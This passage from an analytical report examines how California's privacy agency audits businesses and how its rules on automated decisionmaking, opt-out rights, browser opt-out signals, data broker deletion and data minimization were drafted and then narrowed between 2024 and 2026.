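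Soltani said in that talk that the agency would soon advertise for a chief auditor. In February 2026, a year after he left, it named Sabrina Boyson Ross, who had been a director of public policy at Meta and had held senior privacy and policy roles at Uber and Apple, according to CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Names Sabrina Boyson Ross as Chief Auditor* (2026). The rule quoted in Ross's *Audits Update* (2026) lets the agency audit a business that it suspects of a violation, that has a history of violations, or whose use of personal information poses a significant risk. The agency can arrive unannounced, and it can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant if the business does not cooperate.

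The first audit began in July 2026 and covers gig-economy platforms, such as ride and delivery apps, whose algorithms assign work, influence pay and suspend accounts. It examines whether the platforms answer workers' and customers' access requests completely and within the 45-day legal limit. "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data," Ross said in CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026). Auditors are requesting documents and interviewing staff. They are also testing the platforms' processes directly, the kind of testing Soltani did in 2012. The agency will publish a report on the industry and may refer companies for enforcement, but it appears to have published no findings so far.

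This audit checks whether people can get their data, not whether the algorithms treat them fairly. The agency plans to audit ADMT itself in 2027 but is still looking for methods. In August 2026, its technologists asked researchers how to tell whether a company's guess about a person was a coincidence or "a prediction the business actually used in a decision", as CalPrivacy (2026) put it in a public version. Auditors will need an answer to establish whether the ranking software or a recruiter rejected an applicant.

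Brill's objection about scale also applies to audits, since a small agency can inspect only a few companies at a time. Requiring businesses to pay for outside auditors is one way to address this. According to Appel (2026), in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*, the agency proposed this in November 2026 to check data brokers' compliance with the state's opt-out rule. Outside auditors could inspect many more companies than the agency's own staff, but if each broker chooses its auditor, Nonnecke's worry still applies, though less strongly.

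## Opt-out rights and data minimization

A job applicant who knows that software will judge her may want to refuse. Under the drafts that Soltani's staff wrote, she could have refused three different things, all of which people call "opting out":

- letting software make a decision about her
- letting a business use her personal information to train software
- letting a business sell her information or share it for advertising.

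Opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data, automated decisions, or the use of data for training does not opt a person out of the other two. For example, an employer's software can still reject a job applicant who has stopped the employer from selling her details. The CCPA itself gives people the right to opt out of sale and sharing. The adopted rules keep a much narrower right to refuse automated decisions and contain no right to refuse training.

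### Refusing an automated decision

KQED's report on the March 2024 draft gave the example of an employer that wants software to predict a candidate's emotional state or personality during an interview. The candidate could decline, and the employer could not discriminate against her for doing so. One ground for declining was that hiring was a significant decision. The draft rules also let people opt out of "extensive profiling", as the law firm Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains. That category included profiling of job applicants, so she did not have to show that the prediction determined who got the job.

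The board removed the profiling ground in May 2025. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), people can now opt out only when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision without enough human involvement. CalChamber had asked for this limit in February. The candidate therefore has no right to decline the software if an interviewer understands its prediction, weighs it against her answers and can overrule it. She may have that right if software alone screens recorded interviews. One of the adopted rules' examples of such tools, reported in the National Law Review, is hiring software that evaluates voice, facial expression and gestures.

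Even then, the employer may not have to offer an opt-out. The hiring exception applies if the employer uses the software solely to assess candidates' ability to perform, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer would have to argue that a guess about someone's mood measures her ability to do the job, which seems easier for a receptionist than for an accountant. The earlier draft was stricter, requiring the employer to need the software for that purpose, evaluate it for inaccuracy and discrimination, and adopt policies and training to prevent both. The adopted text no longer requires the employer to evaluate the software.

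The employer can also offer an appeal to a person instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must meet much the same standard that applies to human involvement and consider what the candidate submits. An appeal could help her more than an opt-out if the software has made an obvious mistake. But she can appeal only after the software has rejected her, so she cannot stop it from analysing her face.

Ogletree Deakins also lists an exception for security and fraud prevention, but the board deleted that one. A business may instead refuse an opt-out request it believes is fraudulent.

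The rules include an exception for assigning work and setting pay, similar to the one for hiring, but none for promotion, demotion or dismissal, which the employment law firm Littler includes among significant decisions. An employer whose software fires people without human involvement must therefore offer either an opt-out or an appeal. The board also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, so people have no right under these rules to refuse automated decisions in those areas.

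### Refusing to train the software

In the CPPA's April 2024 letter to Congress, Soltani wrote that California's draft rules "already go farther" than the federal bill, giving as his example a right to opt out of the use of personal information to train ADMT. He had made a similar point at the privacy conference that month, where he described opt-out rights "around training data for AI models", according to IAPP.

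That right never took effect. The board deleted it in May 2025, along with the requirement to mention training in the notice people receive before a business uses ADMT. The CPPA explained in its statement of reasons that it wanted to match the narrower definition of ADMT and simplify implementation "at this time", and that it might revisit the scope of the rules. Soltani had acknowledged in his letter that the draft was not yet law. The federal bill also failed, so it didn't create a right to refuse either.

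A business must still write a risk assessment before it uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions or to train facial-recognition or emotion-recognition technology, according to Manatt. A company developing the interview software may therefore have to consider the risks to the people whose recordings it uses, but those people cannot refuse. The board also removed the draft's references to generative models. Training a general-purpose chatbot now requires an assessment only if the company intends one of the listed uses or triggers the duty in another way, such as by processing sensitive information.

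This loss mattered because it is much easier to honor a refusal before training than to delete someone's data from a finished model. Even so, the right could not have covered the public web pages that the CCPA excludes from personal information, and a model trained without one person's data can still make predictions about her from what it learned about other people.

### One refusal for every website

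Under the CCPA, a business "sells" personal information when it discloses it for money or anything else of value. It "shares" information when it discloses it for cross-context behavioural advertising, which means choosing adverts based on a person's activity on other companies' sites and services. People can opt out of both, but the business itself may still use the information.

Opting out one website at a time takes a lot of work. An opt-out preference signal lets a person do it once, by turning on a setting that makes her browser send the refusal to every site she visits. The CCPA requires sites to honour the signal. No such law required them to honour Do Not Track, the earlier browser setting that Soltani had worked on.

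But few browsers sent the signal. Mozilla, Brave and DuckDuckGo had built in the Global Privacy Control, according to MediaPost's *California Governor Vetoes Bill Mandating Browser-Based Opt-Out Signals*, but Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Apple Safari had not. In December 2023, the agency told its board that those three had over 90% of the market and that their makers had declined to offer a signal, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Debates Scope of Automated Decisions*. The board voted unanimously to seek a law that would require browsers to offer one. Soltani supported the proposal, saying it would also "help incentivize the development of privacy-enhancing technologies".

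The resulting bill, AB 3048, covered mobile operating systems as well as browsers. In a letter asking the governor to veto it, CalChamber (2024) and other business groups argued that browsers and mobile systems already competed to offer clear and effective privacy controls. However, the three largest browsers did not offer the opt-out control that the bill called for.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 20 September 2024, objecting to its mandate on operating systems (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that no major mobile system had an opt-out signal and that developers should address design questions before regulators did. Most browsers, he wrote, either had the option or let users add it with a plug-in. His point about plug-ins is fair, but people have to know the signal exists before they can look for a plug-in. The lack of a signal on phones seems to me a better argument for the bill than against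 it. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, blamed lobbying. He said in the group's *California governor vetoes landmark bill for privacy rights* that industry had "worked overtime to squash this bill".

A year later Newsom signed a narrower version, AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act. The agency sponsored it, according to Sierra Daily News' *California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act*. Bloomberg Government's *California Adds Browser Privacy Opt-Out Mandate* (2025) reported that technology businesses opposed it because much of their revenue comes from advertising that relies on user data. The act is the first state law of its kind and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the duties on ADMT. It requires browsers to offer the signal but omits the operating-system mandate that Newsom had rejected, so the signal will not reach a phone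 app that sends data without using the browser.

Soltani had left by then, but the act does much of what he wanted. Websites may still not comply, since the researchers found in 2026 that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were ignoring data controls. The adopted rules make compliance somewhat easier to check, because a site must now display whether it has processed a visitor's signal. The CPPA has also asked for comments on further rules about signals and on making privacy requests easier, according to its *Laws & Regulations* page.

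People can use the signal only to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. No equivalent setting lets applicants tell an employer that they want a human decision.

### One deletion request for every data broker

A browser signal cannot help much with data brokers, because people rarely visit their websites. Soltani said at the conference that around 500 brokers had registered with the agency by April 2024. He thought people should be able to delete their data from companies "they probably never heard of", AdExchanger reported.

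California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a person send one deletion request to every registered data broker through a state platform. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days and delete matching records within 45 days of receiving a request, with some legal exemptions, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *Plan Ahead*. In his April 2024 letter, Soltani noted that the act also stops brokers from selling or sharing new information about the person. A broker that cannot verify a deletion request must still treat it as an opt-out from sale and sharing. Soltani argued that the federal bill offered only a "Do Not Collect" request, which would have let brokers keep and sell the data they already had.

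This deletion right can affect automated decisions indirectly. If a hiring software supplier buys applicants' records from a broker, an applicant who had already requested deletion may have removed hers from that source, even without knowing that the supplier exists. But the act does not cover information that the supplier gets from the employer or directly from the applicant.

### Behavioural advertising

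The draft rules would have extended the opt-out to advertising based on a business's profiles of its own customers. The CCPA's existing opt-out covers only the sale or sharing of personal information, and a shop that uses its own sales records to choose adverts might do neither.

Lou Mastria, head of the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the industry's self-regulation programme, objected to the draft at the November 2024 board meeting. He said it was "basically asking a shopkeeper to not make recommendations" to customers, according to the CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024). He also argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and contradicted the approach of about 20 other states.

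The comparison is partly persuasive, since most people would not object if a bookseller remembered that they liked crime novels and recommended another. Under the draft, the bookseller could still have recommended books, but customers could have asked not to receive recommendations based on their profiles. The comparison fits a small shop better than a large platform, which may record what people click, what they ignore and whom they talk to.

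Before he joined the agency, Soltani made a broader case against this kind of advertising in *First Things First* (2019), an essay he wrote with Jeff Gary for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that targeted advertising gives platforms a reason to keep people's attention with divisive content and to collect as much information about them as possible. They wanted lawmakers to regulate the business model instead of deciding what people may say online.

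They also doubted that the benefits of targeting outweighed its drawbacks, citing a study that found a targeted advert earned its publisher only 4% more than an untargeted one. That figure leaves out what advertisers and platforms gain, so it cannot show that targeting has little value overall. Their argument about incentives is stronger. It also explains why a privacy regulator might care about adverts that do little harm individually, since other automated systems can later use the same profiles.

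Some adverts matter individually. Gary and Soltani noted that Facebook had settled claims that its advertising practices aided discrimination in housing, employment and credit. Someone who never sees a job advert may never apply, so she can miss out on the job before any hiring software assesses her.

The board nevertheless removed the provision in May 2025. The agency said that not counting advertising as a significant decision would simplify implementation, but it did not endorse the shopkeeper comparison. Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to restore the opt-out, but it made no further substantive changes. Californians can still opt out of cross-context advertising, but the ADMT rules give them no right to stop a business from using its own records to advertise to them.

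### Data minimization

Data minimization covers everyone, not only the people who opt out, because it limits a business to the personal information that its stated purpose requires. The CCPA requires the collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which the business obtained it, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection.

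The CPPA made this principle the subject of its first enforcement advisory, *Applying Data Minimization to Consumer Requests*, on 2 April 2024. The advisory concerned consumer privacy requests rather than AI. Enforcement staff had noticed that some businesses demanded excessive information from people trying to use their privacy rights. A business might, for example, ask for a driver's licence before it would stop selling someone's data. The staff reminded businesses that they may not require people to verify their identity for opt-out requests. For deletion requests, they suggested that a business holding only a name and email address consider whether the email address was enough to confirm who was asking.

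Michael Macko, the deputy director of enforcement, issued the advisory. It did not create new rules, interpret the law or represent the board's views. Soltani said the next day that the advisory was "based on what we are seeing in the marketplace", according to Inside Privacy. He added that the underlying regulations bind businesses but advisories do not.

Under the advisory, businesses were to apply data minimization to every purpose for which they collect, use, keep or share personal information, and training a model is a use. Maureen Mahoney also concluded, in her advice to the board on AB 1008, that the principle applies to AI systems. Soltani does not appear to have said publicly how minimization should limit AI training.

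The regulations take into account the minimum information the purpose requires, how its use could harm people and what safeguards the business has. In their example, an online shop needs a customer's order, payment details and addresses to complete a purchase and confirm it by email. If the shop later used those orders to train software that predicts customers' health, it would struggle to show that this use was compatible with the original sale. Training a model to detect fraudulent orders would be easier to defend.

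The test is less clear when a business states from the start that it collects data to develop AI. More data often improves a model, so it may not be obvious when the business has enough. Minimization can also conflict with testing for bias, which Soltani had urged companies to do. A company that doesn't know its applicants' race will struggle to find out whether its software disadvantages one group. Regulators would have to decide such cases individually, and the advisory gives them little guidance.

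### Opt-outs and binding limits

Critics usually object that opt-outs make individuals do the work. Justin Kloczko argued in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom's Veto of Bill Allowing Consumers to Globally Opt Out* that few people want to refuse data collection thousands of times, one company after another. Soltani had raised the same objection to the federal privacy bill, warning that it could leave people with thousands of different procedures.

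Opt-out signals and the Delete Act answer much of this objection for the sale and sharing of data, though people still have to turn on the setting or make the request. Neither answers it for automated decisions. Someone who applies for 40 jobs may have to read 40 notices and make 40 requests, and she may reasonably worry that employers will think less of her for opting out, even if the law forbids them to penalise her. Neelofer Shaikh, a lawyer at the agency, told the board in March 2024 that it is "much harder to leave your workplace" over intensive profiling than to leave a website. Even if an applicant opts out, employers will still use the software to evaluate everyone who did not.

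Gary and Soltani had recognised part of this problem in 2019, when they wrote that people often could not avoid the harms of targeted advertising except by leaving a platform or using ad blockers. They proposed limits on businesses. Lawmakers could stop platforms from collecting some kinds of information, or from reusing information in a different context. For instance, a company that asks for a phone number for account recovery could not use it for advertising across platforms.

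Such limits also have drawbacks, because they apply even to people who would have agreed to the use, and a regulator has to decide in advance which uses are acceptable. An opt-out seems better where people reasonably want different things, such as whether to see personalised adverts from a shop they like. It is poorly suited to software that does not work, because nobody benefits from being judged by it.

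The emotion-reading software from the 2024 example may be such a case. The draft rules released for comment that November would have required businesses to evaluate certain systems that profile people by physical or biological characteristics, and to adopt safeguards, whether or not anyone objected. The board also deleted that section to reduce businesses' obligations. Consumer Reports asked it to restore the duty to check whether such profiling works and whether it discriminates. Under the adopted rules, an employer that lets the software decide alone must still write a risk assessment, but it may choose whether to consider policies and training to ensure that the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.
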